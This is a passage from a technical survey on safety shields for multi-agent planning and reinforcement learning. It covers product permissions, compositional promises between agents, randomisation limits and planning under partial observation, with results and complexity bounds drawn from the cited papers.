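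Suzuki and Okumura find such a plan by moving agents in a line. One agent steps into a free place closer to the target, the next agent steps into the place the first one left, and so on. The line ends with an agent whose departure doesn't split the group. Each agent in the line behaves like the follower with $D = 1$, which always steps to where its leader has just been.

On a grid, the time to compute one step grows at most with the square of the number of agents. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. In tests where an exact solver found the shortest plan, the pulling method's plans were on average no more than about 1.7 times as long.

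This result applies to identical agents without a deadline. *Exact Algorithms for Multiagent Path Finding with Communication Constraints on Tree-Like Structures* (Fioravantes, Knop and colleagues, 2024) gives each agent its own target and limits the number of steps. In one example, every agent could reach its target in two steps by taking its shortest path, but the team would become disconnected on the way.

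The problem is provably hard even for plans of three steps and a communication range of one move. An algorithm that is fast on large maps whenever the team is small is unlikely to exist for maps in general, but there are such algorithms for some kinds of map. If the map is a tree, for example, planning is fast even on large maps when the team is small and the communication range is short.

Communication through obstacles is another source of difficulty. *Reachability and Coverage Planning for Connected Agents* (Charrier, Queffelec and colleagues, 2019) studies drones that must stay in contact with a base, either directly or through other drones. Its maps list separately where a drone can move and where it can communicate. The paper treats the drones as interchangeable and ignores collisions, but deciding whether they can reach a given arrangement is still PSPACE-complete in general, as Tateo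 and colleagues proved in 2018.

The problem becomes easy if a drone can always travel between two places that are in contact without losing contact on the way, as is typical when communication needs a clear line of sight. The drones can then move out from the base one after another along the chain of links and reach any connected arrangement, so the planner only has to check that the final arrangement is connected.

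The same kind of obstacle matters for a single follower. Suppose the leader and follower are on opposite sides of a long wall that radio signals can pass through. They may be only one metre apart, but if the leader walks away from the wall, the follower can't get around it in time. The deletion algorithm removes such positions from the winning region, so the follower must never let a long wall come between them.

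## Dividing a joint rule among agents that decide separately

Suppose the planner now controls both the leader and the follower, but only until they set off. After that, each robot chooses its own move without knowing the other's next move. Both can see the gap, and together they have to keep it within $D = 2$.

At a gap of 1, the nine joint moves lead to gaps between −1 and 3. Only one breaks the rule, the one in which the leader steps forward and the follower steps back. A central controller would forbid that combination and keep the other eight. Two robots that choose separately can't do this, because neither controls the combination, so one of them has to give up a move altogether. If the leader gives up stepping forward, its two remaining moves and the follower's three make six joint moves. Six also remain if the follower gives up stepping back instead.

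A product permission gives each agent its own list of allowed actions, chosen so that every combination of listed actions is safe. The two divisions above are the largest product permissions at this gap. A more cautious planner could allow each robot only the moves that are safe whatever the other robot does, as the follower had to do when nobody controlled the leader. Under this rule both robots lose a move, although it would have been enough for one robot to lose a move, and only four joint moves remain.

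| Gap | Safe joint moves | Largest product permission | Only moves safe whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 or −1 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 or −2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The robots also have to agree on the division in advance. If each assumes the other has given up its move, both keep all three moves, and the unsafe combination is possible again.

### Why a central shield can't simply be split

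Merging two safe lists of joint actions gives another safe list, so a central controller has one largest shield. This doesn't hold for product permissions, which give each agent its own list of moves and allow every combination of them. For example, merging the two divisions at a gap of 1 would give each robot all three moves, which would allow unsafe combinations.

The better division depends on where the team is going. If the follower never steps back at a gap of 1, both robots can walk forward together but not backward. If instead the leader never steps forward, they can walk together only backward. Under the cautious division, they can't walk together in either direction until they have closed the gap.

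As long as every agent sees the whole joint state, splitting the shield doesn't shrink the winning region. A single safe joint action is a product permission with one action on each agent's list, so the team can stay safe from every state where a central controller could. It can also follow any deterministic joint policy that the central shield allows, including the best one. But splitting leaves the team fewer joint actions to choose from, which matters when the agents are still learning which actions are good or have tasks of their own.

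The cautious division can exclude far more safe joint moves. Suppose the two robots are carrying a tray and must always be at the same position, so that $D = 0$. A central controller can make both step back, both stand still or both step forward. A product permission can contain only one of these options. The cautious lists are empty, because each move is unsafe for at least one move by the other robot.

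### Shields for parts of a map

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues began with a central shield. It checks each joint action and, if the action is unsafe, changes the moves of as few agents as possible. They couldn't compute such a shield for more than two agents on their grid maps.

They therefore divided the map among several shields. In a row of six cells, for example, one shield covers cells 1 to 3 and another covers cells 4 to 6. To enter cell 3, a robot in cell 4 requests to leave one shield and join the other. If another robot is in cell 3, the shield there denies the request and the first robot stays in cell 4. Each shield handles only the few agents in its part of the map, but neighbouring shields have to coordinate whenever an agent crosses a border.

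On four maps with two robots each, unshielded learners still collided occasionally after training, while both kinds of shield prevented every collision. Robots with the divided shield needed 4 to 17 per cent more steps to reach their targets than those with the central one, partly because they sometimes had to wait at borders. In two other tasks with four agents, unshielded agents averaged about 207 collisions in one and 14,419 in the other over 20,000 training episodes, while shielded agents had none. In the task with more collisions, the unshielded agents earned a higher reward than the shielded ones.

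ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tried raising the collision penalty instead. The higher penalty didn't reliably eliminate collisions, and on two of the maps, independent learners stopped trying to reach their targets.

Dividing the map works for collisions because two robots can collide only if they are close together. It suits the distance rule less well, because a leader and a follower may be in different parts of the map when the gap between them becomes too large, and then neither shield monitors both robots.

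In 2022, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis instead split the central shield. As Adalat and colleagues describe it, their method starts from one safe joint action in each situation and adds actions to the agents' lists one at a time. It keeps an addition only if every resulting joint action is safe and each agent can still tell which state the shield is in.

Such a procedure's result can depend on where it starts. At a gap of 2, the robots are safe if the leader's move is no larger than the follower's. Starting from "both stand still", the procedure can add a step back for the leader and a step forward for the follower, which gives four joint moves. Starting from "both step forward", it can add moves only for the leader, which gives three joint moves. In a 2024 paper, the same researchers turned the choice of lists into a logic problem for a standard solver, according to *Generating Local Shields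 for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026).

### Promises in a fixed order

Sometimes an agent can't keep its part of a rule unless it can rely on another agent. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) show this in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* with a line of cars. Every second, each car brakes, coasts or accelerates. It sees its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance to that car. This distance must stay above 0 and below 200 metres for every pair of neighbouring cars.

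If each car is responsible for the distance to the car ahead, which seems a natural division, no separate shield exists for any car with another car behind it. The car behind can hit it. In the model, a crash brings both cars to a standstill, and a car stopped this way can no longer control its distance to the car ahead. Letting the car see what is behind it wouldn't help, since it still couldn't prevent the crash.

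Brorholt and colleagues solve this by letting each car rely on a promise from the car behind. The rearmost car has nothing behind it, so it can promise unconditionally not to hit the second car. The second car's shield assumes that this promise holds and makes the same promise to the third, and so on up the line. In general, if $\phi_i$ is the promise of agent $i$, its shield has to guarantee

$$\phi_i \quad\text{assuming}\quad \phi_1, \dots, \phi_{i-1}.$$

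The order prevents circular reasoning. If two agents each promised to behave safely only if the other did, both could keep their promises while neither behaved safely.

This division greatly reduces computation. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for three cars and stopped after 12 hours, with less than 3 per cent of the work done. When they lowered the distance limit from 200 to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the original 200-metre limit, they computed one car's shield in 6.5 seconds and reused it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten.

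The promises also simplify learning. Because the car behind can't cause a crash, a car's experience depends only on the cars ahead of it. The cars can learn one at a time from front to back, each practising behind cars whose behaviour is already fixed. The safety promises go from back to front.

The ten-car test scored each run by adding up the distances between cars over 100 seconds, with lower scores being better. Shielded cars that chose at random averaged 71,871. A single shielded learner that controlled all the cars hardly improved on this. Cars that learned one at a time scored 26,435, or about 29 metres between cars.

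Brorholt and colleagues also trained an unshielded team with MAPPO, a standard learning method for several agents, with a penalty of 1,600 for every step in an unsafe state. They chose this penalty by doubling it from 100 until safety started to get worse. The best policy reached a cost of 16,854, well below that of the shielded cars, by driving very close and risking a crash. Many other training runs ended with costs above 100,000, mainly because of the penalties.

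That comparison doesn't show how much the separate shields reduce reward, because the best unshielded policy broke the rule. A fairer test would compare the separate shields with a central shield, which Brorholt and colleagues couldn't compute for ten cars.

Their other example is a chemical plant with ten storage tanks. Each tank can open or close its inflows but can't stop material from flowing out to others. No tank may overflow, and the last two, which supply the customers, may not run empty. One of these last tanks can't meet its customers' highest demand from its outside supplier alone, so it also needs material from the tanks upstream. Brorholt and colleagues therefore require that no tank run empty, which is stricter than the original rule. Computing the shields took less than a second. Training the tanks one at a time gave a cost of 172, compared with 292 for central learning and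 291 for the best MAPPO policy.

However, the designer has to find suitable promises by hand. Brorholt and colleagues call this an art and leave automatic methods to future work. The promises also have to be made in order, and there may be no order that works. If two agents control tanks that supply each other, neither can promise to keep its tank from running empty until the other has made the same promise.

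### Promises checked together

Adalat and colleagues remove the need for an order by checking all the promises at once. Their small example has the same structure as the robots at a gap of 1. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the result is unsafe only if both choose 1. The team earns the most if the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. If each agent may use only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must always choose 0. But if the second agent promises to choose 0, the first can choose 1.

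A contract consists of one such promise for each agent. The promises may concern behaviour over time, such as "always stay on the plate until the runner has reached the goal". To certify a contract, a program first checks that the promises together imply the team's safety rule. Then, for each agent, it adds a small monitor to the model that records whether the agent has broken its promise.

Finally, the program runs a version of the deletion algorithm. It keeps a state only if the agents have a product permission there that can't lead to a deleted state or a broken promise. If the starting state is kept, each agent receives its own list of allowed actions for every remaining state.

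This avoids the circularity that Brorholt and colleagues had to exclude. All the promises hold at the start, and every listed combination of actions preserves them for another step, so their validity doesn't depend on each agent assuming that the others will keep theirs. Two tanks that supply each other could pass this test even though neither could make its promise first.

In one task, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs through the doors to a goal. Until the runner reaches the goal, it must always have a way back. Without promises, the runner can't go through the first door, because the agent on the plate might leave. If both agents promise to stay on their plates, the runner can go through. Having to stay hardly limits them, since holding the doors open is their part of the task.

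Adalat and colleagues tested 15 variants of learning algorithms on six tasks. A program listed possible contracts for each task before training and certified the ones that worked.

| Task | Contracts checked | Contracts certified | Separate shields possible without promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in a line | 12,001 | 22 | yes |
| Trains on a single track | 4,097 | 337 | yes |
| Collecting food together | 4,097 | 390 | yes |
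| Connecting routes on a grid | 4,097 | 81 | no |
| Warehouse queue | 1,369 | 16 | no |
| Doors and pressure plates | 2 | 1 | no |

The line of cars here is a smaller version, with two controlled cars and low speeds. In the warehouse, an unloaded robot can block one carrying a requested shelf, and the two may need to make compatible moves in the same step. If a robot were allowed only moves that are safe whatever the other does, it could have no allowed moves at all.

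A stricter contract may be better for the task than one that allows more actions, because it can make it easier for the agents to learn to work together. During training, a selection program therefore tries the certified contracts in turn, switching only between episodes, and increasingly uses those under which the team earns more reward. Adalat and colleagues prove that this switching never breaks the safety rule, and that the team can earn as much reward as under the best safe policy if some certified contract allows that policy.

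In the tasks where ordinary separate shields were possible, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with those shields and nearly as much as a centrally controlled team. Each result comes from only three training runs. The method also depends on the list of candidate promises, which the program kept short by limiting how complicated each promise could be. The agents have to agree on a contract between training episodes, but they don't need to communicate while they act if each can work out its own list from what it observes.

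### Local shields without communication

Yang and Yoshida also have agents act without communicating. Their program finds the joint actions that are safe in the current situation and selects the largest product permission among them. It breaks ties with a fixed rule, so every agent arrives at the same division.

A shared plan can replace some of the information that the agents lack. In one example, two agents move on a grid without seeing anything, so a shield based only on the current observation would have to give them the same lists at every step. No such lists are safe. But both agents know the starting positions and can count steps. Yang and Yoshida gave them a three-step plan that takes both to their targets, and the model checker PRISM calculated a collision probability of zero.

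In another test, the agents chose at random from their allowed actions. On a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles, two unshielded agents collided in 73 per cent of runs. With a cautious shield that often made them stand still, they never collided, but both reached their targets in only about 5 per cent of runs. A more permissive shield also prevented every collision and let them reach their targets in 93 per cent of runs when they could see two cells in each direction.

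With three agents that could see only one cell in each direction, the permissive shield again prevented every collision, but in 41 per cent of runs it reached a point where it had no safe list. When the agents could see two cells, this happened in 2 per cent of runs. The shield permits any next state without a collision, even if it will have no safe list there. These runs therefore do not meet the zero-probability rule, even though no agents collided, because the rule requires a safe action at every step.

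### Private coins and the guarded door

Product permissions also restrict how a team can randomise. If each agent randomises separately, every combination of the actions they might individually choose has positive probability. The team can therefore satisfy the zero-probability rule only if, in every state, those combinations form a product permission. If the agents shared a source of randomness, they could randomise over any set of safe joint actions, including all eight at a gap of 1.

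This doesn't matter if the team only has to stay safe, because it can do that without randomness. It can matter a great deal if the team also has to get past an opponent. At the guarded door, two robots break if they cross together, and the guard can stop a lone robot by scanning it. By crossing with probability $\varepsilon$ in every round, they succeed with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and break otherwise.

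No policy with private coins both succeeds almost surely and never breaks the robots. As long as the game continues, the robots learn only that they are still at the door, so a policy assigns each robot a probability of crossing in each round. If the robots must never break, then in every round at least one of these probabilities must be zero. A guard who knows the policy can always scan the other robot, and then nobody gets through. Every policy that never breaks the robots therefore has a guaranteed success probability of zero.

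For the same reason, no finite penalty can replace the prohibition here. Suppose the team earns 1 for success, loses $P$ if the robots break and earns nothing otherwise. Hiding forever is worth 0. Crossing with probability $\varepsilon$ is worth

$$(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon P = 1 - \varepsilon(1+P),$$

which is positive whenever $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $1/(1+P)$. With a penalty of a million and $\varepsilon$ equal to one in ten million, the risky policy is worth about 0.9. The designer can raise the penalty, but the robots can always respond by crossing less often.

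Discounting makes waiting more expensive but doesn't change this conclusion. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ per round, the same policy is worth

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\big(1-\varepsilon(1+P)\big)}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which is positive for the same values of $\varepsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a penalty of 1,000, for example, crossing with probability 0.0005 is worth about 0.024, still more than hiding.

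The earlier bound on penalties doesn't apply because it relied on there being a smallest positive risk. At the guarded door, the useful policies are all random, and their risk can be made arbitrarily small.

A designer who insists on zero risk must therefore give up the whole task. If the designer accepts a risk of one in a thousand, the team succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, though it takes 1,000 rounds on average. This is about as strong a case for a probability limit as one could make. But a hidden shared coin would be better still, because the robots would then never break and would get through after two rounds on average.

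Brice and colleagues point out that real teams often lack a shared coin, for instance after a network failure cuts some sensors off from others. A list of random bits stored in both robots beforehand could replace the coin, as long as the guard never sees the list and the robots don't lose their place in it.

### The sliding door

Accepting a small risk doesn't always help much. In the sliding-door game, the robots have to push an object towards the open side, and the object breaks if they push in different directions. Brice and colleagues report that if each robot randomizes with its own private coins, they can guarantee success with probability at most 1/3.

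A short calculation shows where this limit comes from. In a given round, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the two robots push left. Both push left with probability $pq$ and both push right with probability $(1-p)(1-q)$. The environment knows these numbers and opens the side with the smaller probability. That probability is at most the geometric mean of the two, which gives

$$\min\{pq,\ (1-p)(1-q)\} \le \sqrt{p(1-q)\cdot q(1-p)} \le \frac{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}{2}.$$

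The last expression is half the probability that the robots push in different directions. So in every round, success is at most half as likely as breaking the object, and the same is true of the whole game. Since the two probabilities add up to at most 1, the robots succeed with probability at most 1/3. They reach this limit if each robot tosses a fair coin in every round, which gives them a 1/4 chance of success and a 1/2 chance of breakage per round.

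The calculation also shows that tolerating some risk helps little in this game. If the robots may break the object with probability up to 0.01, they can guarantee success with probability at most 0.005. A finite penalty can also replace the prohibition here. If the reward for success is 1 and the penalty for breakage is more than 1/2, every policy that might break the object has a value below 0 against the environment's best response, so the best policy is to push the same way every time, which has a value of 0. With a shared hidden coin, however, the robots would again succeed almost surely without ever breaking the object.

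### How hard it is to find a team policy

Brice and colleagues show that private coins cause no computational difficulty for a team that only has to stay safe. Sure, almost-sure and limit-sure safety coincide, so one algorithm can decide whether the team can achieve all three, in time polynomial in the size of the game's description. But the description lists the result of every joint action, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents.

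Adding a goal makes the problem much harder. In *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team*, Brice and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a team with private coins can reach a goal almost surely. A proposed solution can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. The result also covers reach-avoid problems in which the team can't leave an avoid state, because a team that enters such a state with positive probability can't reach its goal almost surely.

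The problem is already this hard for two teammates and one opponent. The proof uses the well-known hard problem of deciding whether a network contains $k$ people who all know one another. In each round, each teammate names a person and a number from 1 to $k$, and the opponent chooses a pair of numbers to check. If the teammates' numbers don't match that pair, they try again. If they match, the two people must know each other, or be the same person if the two numbers are equal. The team wins if this condition holds and otherwise loses for good.

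If the network contains such a group, the teammates can agree in advance who has which number. Each then picks a number at random and names the corresponding person, and they win almost surely. If there is no such group, their separate answers can't all be consistent, and they win with probability at most 3/4. A fast way to find the team's best policy would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether the network contains such a group.

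In their later paper on limit-sure winning, Brice and colleagues show that it is also NP-complete to decide whether a team can get as close to certain success as it likes. The hardness follows from the network game, where the team's best chance is either 1 or at most 3/4, so the team can get arbitrarily close to 1 only if it can reach 1. To show that solutions are easy to check, they describe a family of policies by how quickly each action's probability shrinks as the permitted risk falls. At the guarded door, the probability of crossing shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while the probability of hiding stays close to 1. These rates are enough to decide whether the family works, so a solution doesn't have to list a separate policy for each level of risk.

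Shared randomness helps the team win. It also makes planning easier, because the team acts like a single player and algorithms can then solve both problems in polynomial time.

Many games with private coins can still be solved in practice. Brice and colleagues turned the almost-sure problem into a logic formula and gave it to a standard solver. In one set of tests, a team had to meet in one place without being caught by a pursuer. The solver handled games with more than 97,000 transitions within the ten-minute limit, although it took much longer than for teams with a shared coin. Calculating the highest success probability a team can guarantee was harder. A method that encoded the whole game as one formula ran out of time even on small games, while an approximate method solved the largest games and came close to the exact answers where these were known.

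## When one agent cannot see the other

So far the follower has known the gap before every move. In fog or behind a corner it may go several steps without seeing the leader. It then has to choose moves that are safe for every position the leader could have reached, however unlikely.

### Beliefs and belief supports

The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a set of observations and a function $O$, where $O(o \mid s)$ is the probability of observing $o$ in state $s$. A policy can use only the agent's past observations and actions, so it must treat two histories alike if they look the same to the agent.

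The agent's belief $b$ gives the probability of each state in light of everything the agent has seen and done. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s')\sum_s b(s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'')\sum_s b(s)\,P(s'' \mid s,a)}.$$

The belief support $B$ is the set of states with $b(s) > 0$. Its update is simpler:

$$B' = \{\, s' : O(o \mid s') > 0 \text{ and } P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}.$$

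The agent works out every state that could follow from each possible current state, then keeps the ones that fit the observation. It only needs to know which probabilities are above zero, not their exact values.

For a zero-probability rule, the support is all that matters. The risk of a policy $\sigma$ from belief $b$ is an average over the possible states:

$$\Pr\nolimits_b^\sigma(\text{AVOID}) = \sum_s b(s)\,\Pr\nolimits_s^\sigma(\text{AVOID}).$$

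No term is negative, so the sum is zero only if the risk is zero from every state in the support. Similarly, the probability of reaching a goal is one only if it is one from every state in the support, since an average of probabilities equals one only if each of them does. If two beliefs have the same support, either both are winning or neither is, as Junges and colleagues state.

A planner can therefore replace the infinitely many beliefs with finitely many supports and run the deletion algorithm on those. A support is forbidden if it contains any avoid state.

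Winning states can always be combined, but merging two winning supports may not produce a winning support. Suppose $D = 3$ and the follower is at position 10. If the leader is at 7, the follower can step back, and if the leader is at 13, it can step forward. But if the follower knows only that the leader is at 7 or 13, no move is safe. Removing states from a winning support, however, always leaves a winning support.

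An agent can track the support and still act unsafely. Carr and colleagues gave a learner the support as an additional input but no shield, and it made unsafe choices. The support describes where the agent may be now, but the learner still has to find out where each action leads.

### How long the follower can go without a sighting

Suppose again that $D = 3$, and that the follower last saw the leader at position 10. The leader can step back, stand still or step forward, so the range of its possible positions grows by one position on each side per step.

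| Steps since the sighting | Possible positions of the leader | Safe positions for the follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| 1 | 9 to 11 | 8 to 12 |
| 2 | 8 to 12 | 9 to 11 |
| 3 | 7 to 13 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 to 14 | none |

For any $D$, the leader's two outermost possible positions are $2t$ apart after $t$ steps without a sighting, so the follower can be within $D$ of both only if $t \le D$. After $D+1$ steps, it is more than $D$ from at least one of them, and a leader that has walked steadily in that direction is out of range. Choosing moves at random doesn't help, as it never does when the only goal is to avoid forbidden states. Even a follower that could jump to any position would fail, because no position is within $D$ of both ends.

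If the follower sees the leader at least once every $D$ steps, it can always keep the rule. It walks to the place where it last saw the leader and waits there. If the gap was $z$ at the sighting, then after $t$ steps the follower is at most $\max(|z|-t,\,0)$ from that place and the leader is at most $t$ from it. The gap is therefore at most $\max(|z|,\,t)$, which doesn't exceed $D$. The next sighting reduces the support to one position, and the follower starts again.

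An incomplete observation can also help. If the follower learns after two steps that the leader is beyond position 10, only 11 and 12 remain possible, and the follower can go four steps between sightings instead of three. Knowing that the leader never steps back helps more, because its possible positions then spread in only one direction and sightings may be up to $2D$ steps apart.

A planner that uses expected value may act quite differently. Suppose that $D = 3$, both agents start at position 10, and the leader steps forward with probability 0.9, stands still with probability 0.05 and steps back with probability 0.05. After three steps, the leader is at 13 with probability 0.73. The follower earns 1 if it is at the leader's position at the next sighting and loses 50 if it has broken the rule by then.

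Walking on to 13 is worth about 0.35, but it breaks the rule if the leader has turned back, which has a probability of about 0.008. Waiting at 10 is worth about 0.01. The planner therefore heads for the leader's most likely position, while under the zero-probability rule the follower has to wait where it last saw the leader, even though the leader has probably gone.

### Sensors that never rule anything out

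The rule is more restrictive when observations are noisy. Suppose one of two doors leads to an agent's goal and the other to a fatal drop. The agent can listen for a signal, which points to the safe door with probability 0.8. Once it has heard ten more signals for the left door than for the right, the odds in favour of the left are $4^{10}$ to 1, or about a million to one. Its support still contains both possibilities, because the same signals could have occurred whichever door was safe. The rule therefore forbids opening either door, however long the agent listens.

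By listening longer, the agent can bring its chance of success as close to one as it likes, but never make it exactly one. The task is therefore limit-sure but not almost-sure. With full observation, this gap required two robots with private coins. *Revelations* (2024) proves that there is still no such gap when the agent only has to avoid forbidden states. If policies can bring the probability of staying safe arbitrarily close to one, some policy makes it exactly one. The reason is the same as with full observation, except that the path to a forbidden state may now take up to $2^n - 1$ steps, where $n$ is the number of states.

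### The cost of tracking every possibility

A process with $n$ states can have up to $2^n - 1$ supports, which is more than a billion for 30 states. Junges and colleagues credit *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) with the proof that deciding the reach-avoid problem is EXPTIME-complete, which means that every algorithm for it needs exponential time in the worst case. A winning policy may also need memory exponential in the number of states, because the agent has to remember its support.

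Almost-sure avoidance is EXPTIME-complete even without a goal to reach, according to *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013). But the same paper lists the problem with a general probability limit as undecidable, even for avoidance alone, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

The zero-probability rule has a considerable advantage under partial observation with unlimited time, because only this rule guarantees that an algorithm exists. With full observation, a linear program can handle a positive limit on the probability of reaching a forbidden state, so the choice of rule hardly affects whether a planner can find an answer. A deadline also removes the difference under partial observation, since a planner could then in principle check every policy.

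### Searching for simple policies first

Junges and colleagues avoid listing all the supports. They use a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and extend the winning region piece by piece:

1. They write a formula describing a policy that looks only at the current observation. Its variables record which actions the policy may take for each observation and which states it may reach. The formula requires an action for every observation, marks every possible successor of a reached state as reached, and excludes avoid states.
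2. They give each state a rank and require every reached state outside the goal to have a possible successor of lower rank. A path to the goal then always remains open.
3. The solver looks for a policy that satisfies the formula. If it finds one, the reached states that share an observation form a winning support, which the program stores.
4. They add shortcuts to the formula, so that a new policy may switch to a stored one as soon as the agent's support lies inside a stored support. The new policy must also cover a support that the program hasn't stored yet.
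5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until the solver finds nothing new.

A small maze shows why the shortcuts matter. Three side passages lead down from a corridor, one at each end and one in the middle. The goal is at the bottom of the middle passage, and the other two end in traps. Halfway down, all three look the same.

Suppose the agent knows it is halfway down one of the outer passages, but not which one. It has to go up, but a policy based only on the current observation would also send it up in the middle passage, where it would never reach the goal. The solver first finds a policy for an agent at either end of the corridor. Under this policy, the agent wanders along the corridor until it reaches the middle and then goes down. With that policy stored, the agent in the outer passage only has to go up one step and switch to it.

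This method finished all 12 test problems within the limit of 15 minutes each. Junges and colleagues compared it with a model checker, a program that analyses the whole process of supports in compressed form, which finished only three. An earlier SAT method that searches for a single policy solved four with its standard settings. With settings chosen by hand for each problem, it solved 11 and was sometimes faster than the new method.

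In the problem closest to the follower's, a robot must instead keep its distance from patrolling agents whose speed is uncertain. The larger version has 13,021 states and about $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ supports. The new method found a policy that wins from the start in 40 seconds and finished extending the winning region after about 12 minutes.

Every support that the method stores is winning, but the method can miss some winning supports. Junges and colleagues report that it found the largest winning region in their tests. The model checker, which is guaranteed to find the largest region if it finishes, could confirm this directly for only the three problems it finished.

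### Planning while the agent acts

A planner that has the winning region must still choose among the allowed actions. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) combines such regions with POMCP, a method that plans during the run. Before each move, POMCP simulates thousands of possible futures and picks the action with the highest estimated reward. It represents the belief by a sample of states, called particles.

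Sheng and colleagues tried applying the shield either to the agent's next move alone or to every simulated move as well. They also compared a central shield for the whole model with a factored one, which divides the map into rooms. The factored method starts with the room that contains the goal and computes its winning region. The entrances from which the agent can win then become goals for the neighbouring rooms, and the process repeats outwards.

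The table shows results averaged over ten runs, with the shield applied to every simulated move. An unsafe visit is one occurrence of a forbidden state.

| Task | States | Unsafe visits without shield | Reward without shield | Reward, central | Reward, factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 9-by-9 grid | 82 | 1.9 | 974 | 962 | 964 |
| Refuelling, 9-by-9 | 470 | 40.0 | 742 | 905 | 761 |
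| Refuelling, 12-by-12 | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199 | none within an hour | 934 |
| Collecting rocks, 9-by-9 | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008 | none within an hour | 540 |

No shielded agent visited a forbidden state. In the refuelling tasks, the shield also raised the reward because it kept the robot from running out of energy. In the largest task, it reduced the reward by almost half. Shielding only the next move usually gave lower rewards, including −248 on the larger refuelling map, because the planner still evaluated that move using simulated futures with many unsafe actions.

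Dividing the map can also cause the method to miss winning supports. Sheng and colleagues describe a grid where the only safe route leaves a room, passes through the neighbouring one and returns. The factored method misses this route because it requires each room to have a guaranteed way onward on its own.

The particles weaken the guarantee because, as Sheng and colleagues acknowledge, a sample may omit an unsafe state and so allow a dangerous action. They used 10,000 particles, and a sample of that size would miss a state with a probability of one in 100,000 about 90 per cent of the time. Ten runs without a violation can't rule out such a rare error. Tracking the exact support would avoid this problem but require more computation.

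Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) also divide the model in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*. They compute a shield for each part and pass the support to the next part when the agent crosses a border. They report safe learning in environments about a hundred times larger than earlier model-based methods could handle. They also suggest dividing a problem by purpose, for example into saving fuel and avoiding collisions. For a follower, such a division would need care, because at the distance limit with a nearly empty battery, one shield may allow only a step after the leader and the other only a step towards the charger.

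*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) reports less favourable results for belief supports. It tested a support-based shield on four tasks. One task had too many supports for the shield to be computed. In TaxiNet, an aircraft-taxiing task, no support was winning, plausibly because of noise like that in the two-door example. The paper's own sampling method keeps up to 500 possible beliefs and works on all four tasks, but it uses a probability threshold instead of requiring zero risk.

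### When every agent has its own observations

Agents that share all their observations can still plan as one agent. *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the agents exchange all their observations at every step, without noise or delay. The team therefore has one joint belief and uses it to choose joint actions.

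Without this exchange, the agents have no shared belief. The leader's next move depends on what it has seen, so the follower has to consider the leader's possible positions and observations. The leader has to do the same for the follower and also consider what the follower may think the leader has seen, and this nesting of beliefs has no natural end.

In the earlier example, two robots carry a tray and must always step together. Now they should set off only if a lamp turns green, but only the leader can see the lamp. The robots can send each other radio messages, each of which arrives with probability 0.99.

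No policy lets them set off with zero risk. Suppose they set off in some run. If the last message to arrive before they did had been lost, its sender might have noticed no difference and would still have stepped forward. The receiver would then have had to step forward too, or the tray would have fallen. So they must also set off without that message. Repeating the argument removes every message, so the follower must set off without hearing anything, whatever the colour of the lamp.

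A probability limit makes the task easy. The leader sends three messages, and the follower sets off at an agreed time if at least one arrives. If the messages fail independently, the risk that all three fail is one in a million.

Planning for such teams is also harder. *Distributed Synthesis in Continuous Time* (Hermanns, Krčál and Vester, 2016) proves that, when there is no deadline, no algorithm can decide in general whether two agents with separate observations can reach a goal with probability one. An algorithm can decide this for a single agent in exponential time.

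The proof turns a computer program into a game. Each agent receives a signal at some step and must then spell out, action by action, the complete state of the program's computation. Neither knows when the other receives its signal. If both receive it at the same step, their answers must agree. If one receives it a step later, its answer must describe the state that follows the other agent's answer, and the program must not have halted. A separate check ensures that the starting state is correct. An agent that receives the signal at step $j$ therefore has to give the program's $j$-th state. The agents can succeed with probability one if and only if the program runs forever, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program does.

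For avoidance, Hermanns and colleagues cite Berwanger and Kaiser's 2010 proof that it is undecidable whether players can surely win a three-player safety game with partial observation. Because sure and almost-sure avoidance coincide in finite models, this result also applies to the zero-probability rule.

Planning against an opponent with its own observations is easier than planning for a teammate with its own observations. The planner has to find only one policy and can assume the worst about the opponent, whereas for a team it has to find policies that work together. *Qualitative Concurrent Stochastic Games with Imperfect Information* (Gripon and Serre, 2009) shows that an algorithm can decide whether one agent can reach a goal with probability one against such an opponent. The problem is 2-EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow like $2^{2^n}$.

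The agent may need to choose at random to reach its goal. When the opponent is better informed than the agent, forbidding random choices raises the complexity from exponential to doubly exponential time (Carayol, Löding and Serre, 2015, *Pure Strategies in Imperfect Information Stochastic Games*).

When an agent only has to avoid forbidden states, what its opponent can see doesn't matter, because an opponent that sees nothing and moves at random restricts the agent as much as any other. The follower therefore needs to see the leader every $D$ steps, whether or not the leader is watching the follower.

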